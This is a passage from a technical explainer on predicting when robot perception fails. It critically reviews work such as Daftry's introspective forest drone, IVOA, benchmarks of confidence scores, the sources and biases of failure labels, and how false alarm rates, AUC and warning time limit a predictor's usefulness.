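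A shared layer combines the two branches into one list of features, which a linear support vector machine turns into the failure score, a number between 0 and 1. Because there were too few forest images to train the whole network from scratch, Daftry and colleagues started the image branch from a network trained on ImageNet and the flow branch from one trained on about 20,000 video clips of people performing actions.

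The label on each training image reflected whether errors in the depth map would have misled the planner. During the data-collection flights, the drone also carried a stereo camera, which has two lenses and measures distance more accurately. Software classified each candidate path as free or blocked, once with the ordinary depth map and once with the stereo map. The label was the share of paths for which the two classifications matched.

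Suppose the stereo map shows 30 of 78 paths as blocked. The ordinary map marks 10 of these as free and 2 of the free paths as blocked. It matches the stereo map on the other 66 paths, so the image gets a label of 66/78, or about 0.85. Errors that affect no path, such as a wrong distance to a treetop far above the drone, don't change the label.

This label suits the task better than average depth error, but it counts missed and imaginary obstacles equally, although the stopping rule from the previous section would treat them very differently. The paper on the predictor also does not explain how a share such as 0.85 became a failure score, so a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean a 50% chance of failure.

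The data set contains 60,000 images from summer and winter, in varying light and with varying numbers of trees. Daftry and colleagues trained on 50,000 and kept 10,000 for testing, dividing the images by continuous sequence rather than at random. At 20 frames per second and 1.5 metres per second, the drone moves 7.5 centimetres between frames, so a random split would have put near copies of the training images into the test set. Splitting by sequence makes the test harder, but it does not test the predictor in a different kind of forest. In their companion paper on the drone, they described an image set of the same size, all from the site where the drone flew.

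### Error against the share of images rejected

An error-against-rejection curve shows how much a failure predictor improves the results that a robot keeps. To draw one, researchers rank the test images by predicted reliability, reject the least reliable ones, and compute the average error of the rest, varying the share rejected from none to nearly all. The curve falls steeply if the predictor rejects the worst images first and stays roughly flat if it rejects images at random.

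For example, ten depth maps might include eight with an error of 0.5 metres and two with an error of 3 metres, for an average of 1 metre. A perfect predictor that rejects 20% of the images removes the two bad maps, and the average falls to 0.5 metres. A predictor that rejects one bad map and one good one leaves an average of 0.81 metres.

Daftry and colleagues called the horizontal axis of their curve the "failure rate". They defined it first as the share of images rejected and then, when describing how to draw the curve, as the share kept. Zhang and colleagues' similar curve has the same inconsistency. In both papers, the description of a good predictor matches the second definition, so error should rise from left to right as more images are kept.

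Daftry and colleagues compared their predictor with the depth software's own uncertainty, which they measured as the average variance over the pixels of an image. They repeated the comparison with two other depth methods, a neural network and a non-linear regression. For all three methods, the predictor ranked images better than the variance did. For the regression, which made large errors, the variance was barely better than chance.

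The result favours a separate predictor, but the baseline, depth variance averaged over the image, was weak. Averaging hides local problems, because one trunk with a very uncertain distance hardly changes the average. Pixels washed out by glare may have no depth estimate, and so add no variance. Using the same variance pixel by pixel helped the three-map planner fly further. The predictor had also learned from 50,000 labelled images, while the variance score had no training on failures. A model trained on the variance maps with the same labels would have shown whether the advantage came from looking at the image or from learning from past failures.

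The curve also doesn't test the warning threshold. It depends only on how the predictor ranks the images, but the drone needs a fixed score at which to act. The vertical axis shows average depth error, while the predictor learned to estimate errors about paths. Rejecting an image with a large depth error far from the drone therefore improves the curve without making the drone safer.

Daftry (2016) reported in his master's thesis, *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles*, that the full predictor also beat a version without the flow branch and one with hand-designed features. The accompanying chart has no curves for these versions, so it is unclear how much better the full predictor was.

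### The flights through the forest

During test flights at 1.5 metres per second, the predictor scored every frame. If the score exceeded 0.5, the drone stopped following the planner and moved sideways, up or down without rotating. It did this for three seconds, until reliability had improved, and then returned to normal planning. Daftry and colleagues designed these manoeuvres by hand for faults they already knew about. Avoiding rotation helps the depth software keep tracking, and moving in different directions can take the camera out of glare.

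With the predictor, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average, or about 11 minutes, before a pilot had to prevent a crash. This was further than it flew without the predictor or with an older controller that steered directly from the images. The benefit was larger in dense forest.

The text gives only one distance, the 1,000 metres, and does not specify whether it applies to sparse or dense forest. The bar chart in Daftry's thesis has a panel for each, with a vertical axis that runs to 1,200 metres. Each panel has four bars, for the older controller, the drone without introspection, the drone "with confidence" and the drone with introspection. According to the caption, the drone with introspection did significantly better in both kinds of forest, but the caption gives no statistical test.

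Daftry and colleagues appear to have reversed the tree spacings. They gave about one tree per 6 × 6 metres for low density and one per 12 × 12 metres for high density, but the first spacing is four times as dense as the second. The companion paper and the thesis contain the same mistake.

The number of interventions is also missing, and an average over a few events can change a lot by chance. The companion paper reports just over 2 kilometres of test flights and an average of 580 metres between interventions for the three-map planner. Even if that planner flew the whole distance, it needed only three or four interventions. Over 2 kilometres, a fourth intervention would lower the average from 667 metres to 500. Establishing an average above 1,000 metres with any confidence would take even more flying. The 580 and 1,000 metre averages also come from separate papers, so the difference between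 them does not measure what the predictor added.

The drone flew on a light tether. Daftry and colleagues said that regulations required it and that it did not limit the system's ability to fly freely, but they did not report untethered flights to confirm this. The results also depended on the pilot's judgement, because the pilot intervened when a crash seemed inevitable. A pilot who knew which version was flying might have waited longer with one than with the other.

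The most important missing test is a control with random warnings, because the manoeuvres might have helped even if the warnings had been useless. The drone's depth software relies on nearby objects shifting across the image more than distant ones, and this shift is smallest when the camera moves straight ahead. A few seconds of sideways flight should therefore improve the depth map whether or not anything was wrong with it.

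To separate the two effects, researchers could count how often the predictor triggers a manoeuvre, then fly the drone with the same number of manoeuvres at random times. Suppose the drone averaged 500 metres with no manoeuvres, 800 with random ones and 1,000 with the predictor. The manoeuvres alone would account for 300 of the extra 500 metres, and the predictor's timing for the other 200. Daftry and colleagues did not run this test, so their flights show only the combined benefit of the predictor and the manoeuvres.

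The bar labelled "with confidence" may be a partial substitute. If low confidence triggered the same manoeuvres about as often as introspection did, the gap between the two bars would show the value of better warnings. Daftry did not describe what the drone did in the confidence version or how often either version gave a warning.

The flagged images also do not show whether the warnings predicted real failures. They included over-exposed scenes, fast rotations and open ground unlike the forest in the training data. Daftry and colleagues called the first two groups correct predictions, although they had no accurate depth measurements from these flights to check them against. In a companion paper, they had praised the same depth software for coping with over- and under-exposed images, so some of these warnings may have been false alarms. Open ground may also be easy to handle despite being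 unfamiliar, since it has few trees to hit.

### When a separate predictor beats plain confidence

A separate predictor could help because perception software computes its confidence from the same assumptions that led to its answer. For example, depth software may match a point on one tree trunk to a similar point on the next. Because the match looks excellent, the software computes a small variance, even though the distance is wrong by metres. A predictor trained on such mistakes might recognise a row of similar trunks as a place where depth software tends to fail.

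Classifiers have a similar weakness. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) pointed out that a network reduces many internal features to one confidence value, so many different feature patterns produce the same value. An image can have very unusual features and still get 99% confidence if the unusual part does not affect that value. Their method, CANARY, checks whether the part that confidence ignores is typical of the predicted class. By their main measure, it did as well as or better than maximum softmax probability in 382 of 385 combinations of model and changed conditions.

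The main objection is that a predictor trained in green and leafless woods has no sound basis for scoring input from burnt woods. Adding another model to check the predictor wouldn't solve this, because that model would also need examples from burnt woods.

Benchmarks of image classifiers also give reason for doubt. Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores, novelty scores and learned scores on six image sets, which included altered and unfamiliar images. They rated each score by the area under a curve like the one above, with the share of wrong answers as the error. This area is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. One of the learned scores was ConfidNet, which is added to a classifier and learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true class.

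| Images | Maximum softmax probability | Dropout sampling | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, familiar conditions | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.3% |
| Wildlife cameras, changed conditions | 7.0% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Tissue samples, familiar conditions | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Tissue samples, changed conditions | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.2% |
| Small photographs, unaltered | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Small photographs, corrupted | 9.3% | 8.1% | 8.9% |

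ConfidNet did best on the tissue samples but had about twice the error of plain confidence on the wildlife images. None of the methods Jaeger and colleagues took from the literature consistently beat the softmax scores, with or without dropout sampling, across conditions.

Novelty scores did best on images far outside the classifier's task, and much worse on subtler changes. One test used new kinds of object that belonged to groups the classifier had been trained to recognize. The Mahalanobis distance gave an average error of 15.8%, compared with 7.0% for maximum softmax probability. A classifier can classify many of these unfamiliar objects correctly, so distance from the training data is a poor guide to its mistakes.

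The benchmark also shows that a better failure predictor does not always make a system safer. ConfidNet ranked wrong answers on the small photographs better than dropout sampling did, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so fewer mistakes got through overall. Engineers comparing predictors for a robot should likewise check whether the same effort would prevent more failures if they spent it on improving perception.

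Ranking answers by plain confidence can also fail in practice, because computers often store probabilities with too few digits to distinguish very confident answers. Many of these round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. On the small photographs, this affected 82% of one network's answers at the usual precision. Jaeger and colleagues recommended higher precision or temperature scaling before the conversion to probabilities.

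Later work has not overturned their main finding. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) still described maximum softmax probability as the best score across many data sets and networks, though it cited research from 2023 rather than making a new comparison. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews careful evaluations in which more elaborate methods rarely did better, and a benchmark on medical images in which no score was best in every setting. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) added feature distance to the comparison and also found that confidence-based scores worked best. This is weak evidence because he trained one network once on one data set and did not test changed conditions.

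These benchmarks do not directly refute Daftry and colleagues, because they test classifiers that give one label to each image, and even ConfidNet is an addition to the classifier it evaluates. The drone's system had to predict whether a map of thousands of distances would mislead a planner, and the average variance of those distances is a much cruder summary than a classifier's probability. Robots that act through one learned model raise a different problem. For these robots, *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found that learned scores separated failed runs from successful ones better than scores computed afterwards from an existing model's outputs.

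Plain confidence is therefore the sensible starting point for a classifier whose confidence already ranks its mistakes well. Shin and Kim found that CANARY helped more when the original confidence score was worse, and that engineers could predict how much it would help by testing it on ordinary images. If confidence is close to chance at predicting mistakes, as it was for the drone's regression method, a separate predictor can add much more. But the predictor needs examples of failure from conditions like those the robot will meet. Without them, it may do no better than confidence in the robot's first snowstorm, and a novelty score may be the only one of the three to give a warning.

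Engineers can also combine the scores, as Zhang and colleagues did by adding them. Daftry and colleagues expected a combination to improve their predictor too, but did not test one. A robot that combines the scores can no longer reject a bad image in advance, because it has to run its perception software to get that software's confidence.

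## Where failure data come from and how they are labelled

A failure predictor learns from examples of perception failing, and a robot that works well produces few. At the forest drone's speed and frame rate, one intervention every 1,000 metres means only one near-crash for roughly every 13,000 images. Engineers could collect failures faster by letting the drone hit trees, but each crash might destroy the drone.

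In their 2023 paper, Rabiee and Biswas got round this shortage by learning from small errors, as in the path-planning work described earlier. For example, software that works out a robot's position by following points in the camera image sometimes follows points on the robot's own moving shadow. Those points give wrong measurements, but the position stays accurate as long as most points are good, and the software fails only when most of them lie on the shadow. A predictor can learn from the harmless cases that shadows are unreliable, and so help prevent the failure. This only works for failures that also occur in milder forms, because a failure that happens suddenly and in full provides no earlier small errors to learn from.

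### Sources of labels

Recording inputs to train a predictor is easy, but each input's label has to come from a source more reliable than the perception software, and every available source misses some failures.

A supervisory sensor is a more accurate sensor that a robot carries only while it gathers data, like the stereo camera on the drone. It can label every frame and show which part of the image misled the robot. But a depth sensor can't detect errors that leave the distance correct, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a signpost. The sensor may also be expensive, so Rabiee and Biswas suggested fitting it to a few robots in a fleet and installing the resulting predictor on all of them. Software that is too slow to run in real time can also provide labels. After a run, it can build an accurate three-dimensional model from the recorded images, and engineers can compare the robot's real-time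 estimates with the model.

A robot can find some of its own perception errors without an extra sensor by comparing its estimates over time. As it approaches a tree, it sees the trunk from more positions and its distance estimate usually improves, so a later estimate can reveal an earlier error. But if the robot never detects a glass door, its estimates stay consistent until it collides with the door, and the comparison misses the failure.

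Human takeovers, such as the interventions that Daftry and colleagues counted, are closer to what engineers want to prevent. But a takeover labels the task rather than perception, so someone still has to review the recording to find whether the depth map, the planner or a gust of wind caused the problem, and in which frames it began. A takeover also prevents anyone from seeing whether the robot would have failed, so a nervous pilot produces more "failures" than a calm one. Some robots ask for help themselves. According to *INSIGHT* (2025), which covers robots controlled by a single learned model, each request can resolve the immediate problem and provide another training example. However, a robot asks only when it detects high uncertainty, so its confident mistakes produce no requests.

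In a simulator, engineers know the exact distance at every pixel and can label every error. They can add snow or stage a collision at no risk, but a predictor may learn the peculiarities of simulated images. Engineers can also inject faults such as blur into real recordings. *Guardian* (2025), a paper on detecting robot-arm failures, notes that real recordings are more faithful than simulation but take human effort and give less control over the failures.

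Engineers can also take a robot into difficult conditions on purpose, such as low sun or wet floors. This yields more failures per hour but no labels, so they still need one of the other sources. It also makes failures look more common than they are. Suppose perception fails on 1% of frames in ordinary use and on 20% of the frames collected in difficult conditions. If the two sets differ only in how often failures occur, engineers can correct the predictor's output using odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p):

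corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds of failure in use ÷ odds of failure in the training data).

A prediction of 50% has odds of 1. The correction multiplies these odds by (0.01/0.99) ÷ (0.20/0.80), or about 0.04, which gives a probability of just under 4%. Without the correction, the robot would stop far too often. But failures in rain usually look different from failures on a dry day, and the correction doesn't account for that difference.

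### IVOA: labelling with a depth sensor

In *IVOA* (introspective vision for obstacle avoidance), Rabiee and Biswas (2019) used a supervisory sensor to train a predictor for a small wheeled robot. The robot detected obstacles with a pair of ordinary cameras. During data collection it also carried a Kinect, a depth camera that uses infrared light. A person drove the robot with a joystick, and the researchers processed the recordings afterwards.

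For each pair of images, Rabiee and Biswas's software lays a grid of points on the ground in front of the robot. At each point, the stereo software determines whether the space within 10 centimetres is free of obstacles, and a second program does the same with the Kinect's depth image. The labelling algorithm then compares the two answers, which gives four possible results. It does not compute a path, although Rabiee and Biswas described the method as finding where two plans diverge.

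| Kinect | Stereo vision | Label |
|---|---|---|
| free | free | true negative |
| free | obstacle | false positive |
| obstacle | free | false negative |
| obstacle | obstacle | true positive |

The software then calculates where the ground point appears in the left camera's image, cuts out a patch of 100 by 100 pixels there, and stores it with the label. Suppose a shiny floor reflects a lamp, and the stereo software detects a hole where the Kinect measures flat ground. The patch that shows the reflection becomes a false positive, and the patches of dull floor beside it become true negatives.

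Rabiee and Biswas trained a neural network with the AlexNet architecture to estimate the probability of each of the four labels for an image patch. Once the network is trained, the robot no longer needs the Kinect. The software cuts each new image into overlapping patches and runs the network 20 times on each patch with dropout, making no prediction where the outputs vary too much. It then combines the results into a map of likely errors.

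The data came from 1.4 kilometres of driving, indoors and outdoors, on carpet, tile, asphalt and concrete, some of it wet. This produced 120,000 frames and about 6 million patches. The predictor identified the right label about 90% of the time, averaged over the four classes. When Rabiee and Biswas kept only the 70% of patches on which the predictor was most certain, its accuracy rose to over 96%.

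The higher figure leaves out the 30% that the filter discarded, which on a moving robot would be parts of the scene with no prediction. The filter removed about the same share of each class, so it also discarded about 30% of the real failures. Averaging over the classes also gives rare failures as much weight as common successes, so 96% does not show what share of the warnings would be false alarms.

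To find out what kinds of failure the predictor had learned, Rabiee and Biswas took the most confident half of its predicted failures and grouped them by the network's internal features. One group contained reflections and glare, and the other contained dark strips along the bottom of walls. They chose to look for two groups after inspecting a plot, so these groups may also contain rarer kinds of failure. Some of the labels behind the wall-strip group may be wrong, because a slight misalignment between the Kinect and the cameras would produce disagreements along the edges of obstacles even where the stereo software was right. The researchers had calibrated the sensors against each other, but they did not report how often the labels were wrong.

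Rabiee and Biswas repeated the training for a second stereo program, ELAS, which reconstructs the whole scene instead of checking selected points. In one of their examples, both programs mistook a reflection on tiles for a hole, but only the original program missed a blank wall. The two trained predictors correctly showed this difference. Neither predictor steered the robot, and the researchers left the use of predictors in planning for later work.

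### An error as the difference between two estimates

The 2023 paper extends the method from four labels to errors of any size. In the notation used earlier, the robot's estimate is x̂ = x + e, the true state plus an error. The estimate from a supervisory sensor has an error of its own, so x̂ₛ = x + eₛ. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown true state:

x̂ − x̂ₛ = e − eₛ ≈ e, if eₛ is small.

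If the stereo software places a trunk at 4.6 metres and a laser scanner places it at 4.0, the training sample is labelled with an error of 0.6 metres.

Without a better sensor, the robot can use its own later estimate of an earlier state:

eₜ ≈ x̂ₜ − H(x̃ₜ₋δ).

Here x̃ₜ₋δ is the robot's estimate, made at time t, of the state a little earlier, and H updates that state to the present. Suppose the robot has worked out, after many frames, that the trunk was 5.0 metres away a moment ago, and the robot has since moved 1.0 metre towards it. The trunk should now be 4.0 metres away. If the latest estimate is 4.6 metres, the sample is again an error of 0.6 metres.

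This method relies on estimates of past states becoming more accurate as observations accumulate. Rabiee and Biswas presented it as a way to train without a supervisory sensor, but when they applied it to their position-tracking software, they used a laser scanner to check that the estimated camera motion was accurate enough to produce labels. Their results therefore do not show how well the method works on a robot that has only cameras.

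Once the robot has collected a set of errors, training adjusts the predictor's parameters θ so that its predicted distribution of errors matches the observed one:

θ* = arg min D(φ̂_θ(z, y), Ψ).

The predictor's inputs z and y are the same as before. Ψ is the distribution of the collected errors, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. For depth, Rabiee and Biswas simplified the distribution to three ranges: too near, about right and too far. Suppose the training data contain 100 similar patches of blank wall, and the depth estimate was too near on 10 of them, about right on 60 and too far on 30. The best prediction for another such patch is then 10% too near, 60% about right and 30% too far.

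### A separate predictor against ensembles and dropout

Rabiee and Biswas tested this on GA-Net, a neural network that estimates depth from two images. They used a driving simulator, which supplied the true distances, and counted a pixel as a failure if its estimated depth was wrong by more than a metre. They trained on part of the data from a simulated city and tested on new routes there and in a residential neighbourhood not used in training.

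The alternatives were an ensemble of three GA-Nets and one GA-Net with dropout, run three times per image. Both produce a standard deviation σ for each distance, in metres, which Rabiee and Biswas converted into a probability of failure:

p(failure) = 1 − erf(1/(σ√2)).

This is the chance that a normally distributed error exceeds one metre. It is about 5% when σ is 0.5 metres and 32% when σ is 1 metre. Both methods also used an extra variance term tuned on the training data. Without this tuning, both were badly overconfident, and dropout flagged almost no failures.

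The published precision and recall make sense only as averages of separate scores for failing and good pixels. Untuned dropout flags almost nothing yet has a recall of exactly 0.5, the average of 0 for failing pixels and 1 for good ones. Its other scores then imply that about 2.5% of pixels failed in the city and 4.7% in the neighbourhood. Solving for the failing pixels alone gives these approximate results.

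| Method | City: precision / recall | Neighbourhood: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor | 27% / 80% | 25% / 74% |
| Ensemble of three | 34% / 74% | 36% / 72% |
| Dropout, three runs | 19% / 67% | 28% / 72% |

Neither the separate predictor nor the ensemble was clearly more accurate. The separate predictor found slightly more failures but raised more false alarms, which made up about three-quarters of the pixels it flagged. The ensemble had the better F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in both places. The separate predictor had the best negative log-likelihood, a measure of how well predicted probabilities fit the actual errors. Combining three separate predictors made little difference in the neighbourhood.

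The methods differed more in computing time and memory. The separate predictor took 16.7 milliseconds and 17 megabytes of memory, while either alternative took about 245 milliseconds and 222 megabytes. But a robot with a separate predictor still has to run GA-Net to get its depth map. If the 245 milliseconds cover three runs of the network, one run takes about 82 milliseconds, and the robot needs roughly 98 milliseconds in total. That would make it about two and a half times as fast as the ensemble, although the predictor alone is about fifteen times as fast. Rabiee and Biswas did not test larger ensembles, which would be slower but might be more accurate.

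Because the simulator's labels were perfect, the predictor also trained without the errors a real supervisory sensor would introduce. Rabiee and Biswas trained the predictor on the same part of the city data as GA-Net. A network usually makes fewer errors on images it has trained on, so the predictor's training labels probably made GA-Net look more reliable than it would be on a new street.

### Biases in the labels

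A supervisory sensor can fail in the same conditions as the cameras. Suppose a car stands 12 metres ahead in fog, and both the cameras and the sensor place the nearest surface at 20 metres. Both errors are 8 metres, so e − eₛ is zero and the software labels the image as a success. A predictor trained on many such images learns to predict success in fog, even though the cameras fail there.

IVOA had a milder version of this problem. Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor data only when there was little sun. Glare was one of the two main kinds of failure they found, but the data could include few of its worst outdoor cases. They recommended laser scanners as the ideal supervisory sensor because these work at longer range and in more kinds of weather. Engineers can also discard readings that the sensor marks as poor, which removes some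 wrong labels but leaves the predictor with no examples from those conditions.

Labels also cover only the places where a robot has collected data. In the simulator, the share of failing pixels nearly doubled from the city to the unfamiliar neighbourhood, and the separate predictor's recall fell by about six percentage points. Rabiee and Biswas's remedy is to keep collecting data wherever the robots work, but this does not help a robot on its first visit to a place.

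The way researchers split data between training and testing can hide this weakness. IVOA's 120,000 frames cover 1.4 kilometres, so neighbouring frames are about a centimetre apart. A random split would have filled the test set with near copies of training frames, as it would have for the drone, so Rabiee and Biswas assigned whole runs to either training or testing. Both sets still included every type of terrain, so the 96% does not apply to types of floor absent from the training data.

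The labels record the mistakes of one version of the perception software. A predictor trained on IVOA's original stereo program would warn about the blank wall even after engineers had switched to ELAS, which detects it. Engineers have to retrain the predictor whenever the perception software changes, although Rabiee and Biswas expected a little extra training to be enough after a small update. If engineers kept the supervisory sensor's recordings, they can run the new software on the old data and compute new labels without another drive.

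### Finding and making more failures

Recent work gets more failure examples out of existing data. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on a large collection of photographs in which annotators had already marked every person. They labelled an image unsafe if the detector missed anyone. Their predictor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image network, and warns when the two diverge.

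On 2,693 new photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the predictor accepted, it found 84.5%, with the threshold set for a false alarm rate of 5%. The 84.5% excludes people in rejected photographs, so rejecting crowded scenes would also raise it. On images of rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of people in the images that the predictor accepted, compared with 67% to 68% in those accepted by three novelty scores based on the detector's own features. Two of those scores did better than the predictor on sketches.

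Zimmermann and colleagues labelled failures on the same photographs used to train YOLOv8, so their labels have the same bias as in the GA-Net experiment. Engineers who can train the detector themselves could avoid this bias by dividing the photographs into five parts, training on four, labelling failures on the fifth, and repeating until every part is labelled. This takes five rounds of training, and the labels record the failures of five slightly different detectors.

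Researchers who work with robot arms have begun to create examples of failure. *Guardian* describes a method that breaks successful demonstrations into steps and automatically generates failed versions of them, both in simulation and from real recordings. The method also creates extra examples of success by swapping the start and end images of a recording, so that a robot opening a drawer appears to be closing it.

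*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) used recordings of real failures to generate videos of new ones. It relied on a world model, a network that generates video from a starting image and a sequence of robot movements. The researchers gave the model the opening scene of a successful run and the movements from a failed one, such as a run in which the robot dropped a reel of electronic components. The model then generated a video of what might have followed. From 108 attempts, they kept 75 clips of failures. Six showed a different failure from the intended one, so the researchers labelled each clip by what happened in it.

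A detector trained on 66 real recordings found 28 of 36 failures in a separate recording session and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 successful runs. With the 75 generated clips added to its training data, it found 33 of the failures and raised no false alarms. Santhosh and colleagues called the comparison preliminary, and the gain in detection was only five failures. The failures were task failures, such as a missed grasp. The method moves a faulty motion into a new scene, which does not create glare or fog, so it would need substantial changes to supply perception failures.

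Another approach is to use mostly simple labels. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*, trained a model on many success-or-failure labels and a few detailed explanations, because real failures are subtle and explanations are expensive to collect.

### Why not retrain perception instead?

Zhang and colleagues doubted that knowing where perception fails is enough to improve it. When engineers also have the correct labels, retraining can work very well. In *iTeach*, Jaykumar P, Salvato and colleagues (2024) built a system for correcting the software that outlines separate objects in a robot's camera image. A person wearing a mixed-reality headset sees the robot's outlines drawn over the real scene. When they notice a mistake, they move the cluttered objects apart while the robot records, then mark each object in the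 last frame by looking at it and speaking. Other software carries these marks back through the video to the cluttered frames that caused the mistake. About 20 seconds of work yields 150 to 300 labelled frames, and the robot has a retrained network within 25 minutes.

The software's score rose from 26.1 to 62.8 out of 100 after a single correction, and reached 80.7 at its best. These figures are flattering for several reasons. The original network had trained only on synthetic images, so it had a lot of room to improve. The test covered three scenes, and Jaykumar P and colleagues used test scenes to decide which version of the network to keep. The robot's task performance also improved much less than its perception, with successful attempts at picking up and placing objects rising from 65 to 72 out of 100. Still, retraining quickly removed most of the problem for mistakes like these.

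More training cannot remove errors that come from missing information. Suppose glare has turned part of an image completely white, and a trunk stands behind such glare 30% of the time. The pixels are the same whether the trunk is there or not, so perception that has to choose between "trunk" and "clear" will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Rabiee and Biswas, like the designers of ALERT, argued that the predictor has an easier job, because it only has to recognise that the image contains too little information.

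A separate failure predictor is less useful if perception can give probabilities. A well-calibrated detector would report a 30% chance of a trunk, and the robot would need no separate predictor. The predictor is most useful when the software gives a single answer or its stated uncertainty is unreliable. Rabiee and Biswas's training labels also don't distinguish errors caused by missing information in the image from errors the software made in interpreting it. Both appear as a disagreement with the depth sensor, so their predictor learns both. Grouping failures by appearance, as they did with IVOA, can help engineers decide which ones to fix. For example, they may be able to fix errors caused by a dark strip along a wall, but probably not those caused by a washed-out image.

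Engineers can do both by using the robot's uncertainty to choose which examples to label. Triebel and colleagues tested this in 2013 on the task of mapping traffic lights along a drive through Paris. In each round, a classifier sorted 1,000 image windows into traffic lights and background. It then selected up to 50 windows to be labelled, all with a normalised entropy above 0.97, which means a probability between about 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers used existing labels instead of asking a person. The classifier trained again with the new examples and went on to the next 1,000 windows.

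The informative vector machine started out worse than the support vector machine but had overtaken it by the third round and stayed ahead. Choosing the most uncertain windows improved both classifiers faster than choosing at random.

A classifier might do well in such a test only because it learns faster from any data. Triebel and colleagues therefore had each classifier choose a set of windows, then trained new copies of both classifiers on each set. Across 100 repetitions, both did better with the examples chosen by the informative vector machine, so its uncertainty was evidently a better guide to which examples were useful. The later correction to the team's decision experiments probably matters little here, because the fault affected probabilities close to zero, while the windows were chosen using probabilities close to one half.

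Neighbouring frames are a problem in this experiment because the car recorded 25 images a second, and the windows added to the training data came from the same stretch of video as the next round's test windows. A classifier could therefore be trained on one view of a traffic light and then tested on an almost identical one. This is a legitimate advantage for mapping that street, but the improvement may not carry over to other streets.

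Labelling only the images a classifier is uncertain about misses its confident mistakes. A supervisory sensor finds errors regardless of the classifier's confidence, so engineers who want to correct those mistakes need labels from the sensor as well as labels for the uncertain images.

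## How good a failure predictor has to be

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a failure predictor is useful. If perception fails on one frame in 10,000, a predictor that never warns is right on 99.99% of frames. Operators need to know what share of failures the predictor misses, how many false alarms it raises per hour, and how much warning time it gives before the robot can no longer avoid harm.

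### Why most warnings of rare failures are false

Suppose a predictor catches 99% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of good frames. At 20 frames a second, a robot processes 72,000 frames an hour. If perception fails on about 7 of them, the predictor catches nearly all 7 but also raises about 720 false alarms. The robot gets a warning about every five seconds, and only about one in 100 is correct.

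Catching the last 1% of failures would hardly change this, because the false alarms come from the good frames. The table shows the effect of lowering the false alarm rate while the predictor still catches 99% of failures.

| False alarms, share of good frames | False alarms per hour | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 72 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 7 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.7 | 91% |

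Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often perception fails overall. In a test set where perception fails on one frame in 20, the predictor in the top row would look excellent, because 84% of its warnings would be real. Researchers often collect extra failures for their tests, so the precision they report can be far higher than the predictor's precision in use.

By the stopping rule described earlier, a robot should sometimes ignore such a predictor. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is 0.99%. A warning from the predictor in the top row raises the probability of failure from 0.01% to 0.98%, which is just below the threshold even if every perception failure leads to a collision. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad, the robot should stop at every warning, but then it would hardly move. A milder fallback, such as slowing down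 slightly, makes more false alarms tolerable.

Counting frames can exaggerate the problem, because both failures and false alarms tend to last for several frames. The 7 failing frames might belong to one failure that lasts a third of a second. The 720 false alarms might come in 36 one-second bursts, whenever the robot passes a shiny stretch of floor. An operator would then get one real warning and 36 false ones per hour.

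Engineers can also smooth the predictor's output over time, for example by ignoring a warning unless it appears on three frames in a row. If false alarms occurred at random, three in a row would occur about once in a million frames, or once in 14 hours. But a reflection that stays in view for a second sets off 20 false alarms in a row, and the rule does not filter out such a burst. The rule also delays each real warning by two frames, or a tenth of a second, and misses failures shorter than three frames.

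*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses a longer window for a two-armed robot. It averages each score over 50 samples, with the most weight on the latest, and judges the whole run by the highest average. Judging whole runs is more realistic because small false alarm rates per frame add up. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a 20-second run of 400 frames has a 98% chance of at least one.

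### What the area under the curve leaves out

Papers often summarise a predictor's performance by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of good inputs flagged, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen good input. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

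A predictor with an AUC of 0.99 can be useless when failures are rare. Suppose it scores 99% of good frames below every failure and the other 1% above every failure. To catch even one failure, the robot has to accept false alarms on 1% of good frames, or 720 an hour. Another predictor might score 90% of failures above every good frame and the other 10% below every good frame. Its AUC is only 0.90, but it can catch 90% of failures with no false alarms. The AUC averages over all thresholds, but when failures are rare, a robot can use only thresholds with very low false alarm rates.

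*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) reports a similar gap in practice. It tests two object detectors as fire alarms on 4,306 photographs, with three ways of turning each detector's output into one score per image. Every combination had an AUC of at least 0.99. With thresholds chosen to miss 5% of the images that showed fire or smoke, the detectors raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images that showed neither. With thresholds chosen to miss only 1%, the false alarm rate was 6.7% to 21.9%. Some images of fire scored zero because the detector found nothing in them, so a strict target requires a threshold so low that many harmless images also count as fires.

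### How early a warning must come

A car travelling at 30 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs

30 ÷ 6 = 5 seconds and 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres

to stop. These figures leave out any reaction time. If the software or the driver takes one second to react, the car covers another 30 metres first and needs 105 metres in all. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so at half the speed the car would need only about 19 metres of braking.

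A late warning can still reduce the harm. If the car starts braking 60 metres before a stationary lorry, it hits the lorry at about 13 metres per second instead of 30. But a test that counts any warning before the collision as a success does not distinguish this late warning from one that prevents the crash.

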